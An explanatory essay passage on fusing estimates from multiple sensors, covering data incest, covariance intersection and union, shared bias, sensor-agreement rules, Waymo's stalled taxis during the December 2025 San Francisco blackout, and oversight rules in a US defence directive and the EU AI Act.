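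The problem gets worse when systems pass estimates back and forth. Suppose that two command posts start with the same track from one radar, then take turns sending each other their latest estimate. Each time, the recipient treats the message as new information. After six messages, the stated variance has fallen from 4 to 0.19, although neither post has received any new data. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call this repeated use of the same information "data incest".

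The false precision then makes it hard for a good source to correct the error. If an independent sensor with variance 4 reports a different position, it should get half the weight, but the standard rule gives it only 1/22.

Covariance intersection avoids this. Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit it to Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann, who introduced it in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂, the rule is

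1/P = ω/P₁ + (1−ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω × x₁/P₁ + (1−ω) × x₂/P₂)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the system chooses to make P as small as possible. For the two tracks,

1/P = ω/4 + (1−ω)/4 = 1/4

so P is 4 whatever ω is.

Bochardt and Uhlmann explain that the rule increases each variance before combining the tracks. With ω = ½, each variance of 4 becomes 8, and combining two independent tracks of variance 8 gives a variance of 4. The increase is just large enough to cover any correlation between the errors.

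If the tracks are independent, covariance intersection overstates the variance of their average, reporting 4 instead of 2. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, prove that no other rule of the same general type can do better while remaining safe for every possible correlation. A designer who wants more precision has to find out how the errors are related. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring correlation.

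For a single quantity, such as distance along a route, covariance intersection never does better than the more precise of the two tracks. It is more useful in two dimensions. Suppose one track has a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is about 1.9 in both directions. This is higher than the 0.9 or so that would be justified if the errors were independent, but far lower than the 16 that each track has in one direction.

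### Why a shared bias remains

Covariance intersection protects against counting random errors twice, but like a plain average, it keeps any error common to both tracks, because it changes only the weight each track receives and the weights still add up to 1. If a false satellite signal moves both tracks 10 kilometres east, the combined track will be 10 kilometres off as well, while its stated typical error is 2 kilometres.

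Trumpf and colleagues' proof assumes that neither estimate is biased. Bochardt and Uhlmann similarly require each track's stated variance to be at least as large as its actual mean squared error. If a track has a variance of 4 square kilometres and a bias of 10 kilometres, its mean squared error is 10² + 4 = 104 square kilometres. If an operator knew enough to enter 104, the rule would give the correct variance, but the position estimate would be no more accurate.

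An attacker can also exploit the choice of ω. For a single quantity, P is smallest when all the weight goes to the track with the smaller stated variance, so a false track replaces the real one if its stated variance is smaller.

Bochardt and Uhlmann describe another rule, covariance union, for when two tracks contradict each other and one must be wrong. The rule merges them and widens the stated uncertainty enough to cover both. Two tracks 10 kilometres apart, each with variance 4, become one at the midpoint with variance 4 + 5² = 29. This at least warns the crew, although an attacker who can insert one absurd track can make a good track look nearly useless. Covariance union doesn't help with a shared bias, because two tracks with the same bias agree.

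### Holding, slowing down or asking a person

When data look implausible, a system can wait, continue more slowly or ask a person to decide. The price bounds in lending programs are an example of this kind of safeguard. Waiting is not always safe, since a ship under missile attack has no time to wait and an airliner cannot stop in the air.

Two sensors can limit when a system acts if it acts only when both agree. Suppose each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases.

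| Act when | Real threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone reports | 5% | 1% |
| Both report | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Either reports | 0.25% | 1.99% |

Requiring sensors to agree before the system acts nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles missed threats. This is a good rule if a wrong action is much worse than a missed one. Asking a person when the sensors disagree could reduce both errors, but only if the person has time, has some information that the sensors lack, and isn't needed by every system at once.

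### Waymo's stalled taxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. The cars had accurate data about the signals and were designed to treat dark ones as four-way stops, where drivers take turns.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on one Saturday. The cars' requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", staff fell behind, and the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

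Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or staff, but invented figures show how such a queue grows. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. If the requests are unrelated, the staff will probably never see a minute with more than 40. If a blackout raises the rate to 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. A waiting car may send no new requests, which would slow the growth, but it may also be standing in a traffic lane.

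The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If the cars and staff needed those networks, the outage both increased the number of help requests and made them harder to answer. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation.

Stopping is a sensible response for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, but hundreds of stopped cars can close a street. According to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to move them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

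Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings partly support his view. But each car was also designed to send its own query about its junction, so one blackout produced a large number of separate queries. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance has limits and that regulators should set rules for its use.

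Waymo has since begun giving its whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests, because cars could treat a dark signal in a known blackout area as expected. But the outage information is also a new shared input, and if it is wrong, every car in the area may make the same mistake without sending a request. Extra staff would avoid this risk but would be idle on most days. A cheaper precaution would be for a car to pull over, if it can do so safely, when its request has gone unanswered for about a minute.

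### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main cost | Delay | False alarms | Resistance to deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconfliction | Unused airspace, time or frequencies | Little, once everyone has the plan | A friendly unit that strays from the plan may look hostile | Weak if the enemy learns the plan |
| Independent sensing | Another sensor or record, and its upkeep | Milliseconds to many minutes | Few if both must agree, more if either is enough | Good, unless the attacker can reach both sources |
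| Covariance intersection | Lost precision when sources really are independent | Almost none | Extra uncertainty may prompt needless checks | Weak against a false track that claims high precision |
| Limits on action | Staff and lost service | Seconds to days | Frequent in unusual but harmless conditions | Can prevent a harmful act, but lets an attacker cause a stoppage |

Covariance intersection takes so little computation that a designer who doesn't know how two tracks are related has little reason not to use it. Independent sensing is the only one of the four remedies that can show that a plausible shared value is wrong, and it is often the most expensive. The other two can reduce the harm from an error nobody has noticed. For example, a corridor can protect an unidentified jet, and a speed limit can give a vehicle that is misreading its surroundings more time.

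### What official rules require

A 2023 US Defense Department directive required an autonomous weapon to break off an attack, or ask an operator before continuing, if it could not complete the attack within the time and area its operators intended. The rule is sound, but a weapon that receives a false satellite position may wrongly calculate that it is still inside the permitted area.

The European Union's AI Act will require two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The requirement takes effect when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people may well catch a careless comparison, but if the database has the wrong name under the photograph, both can correctly confirm that the faces match and still identify the wrong person.
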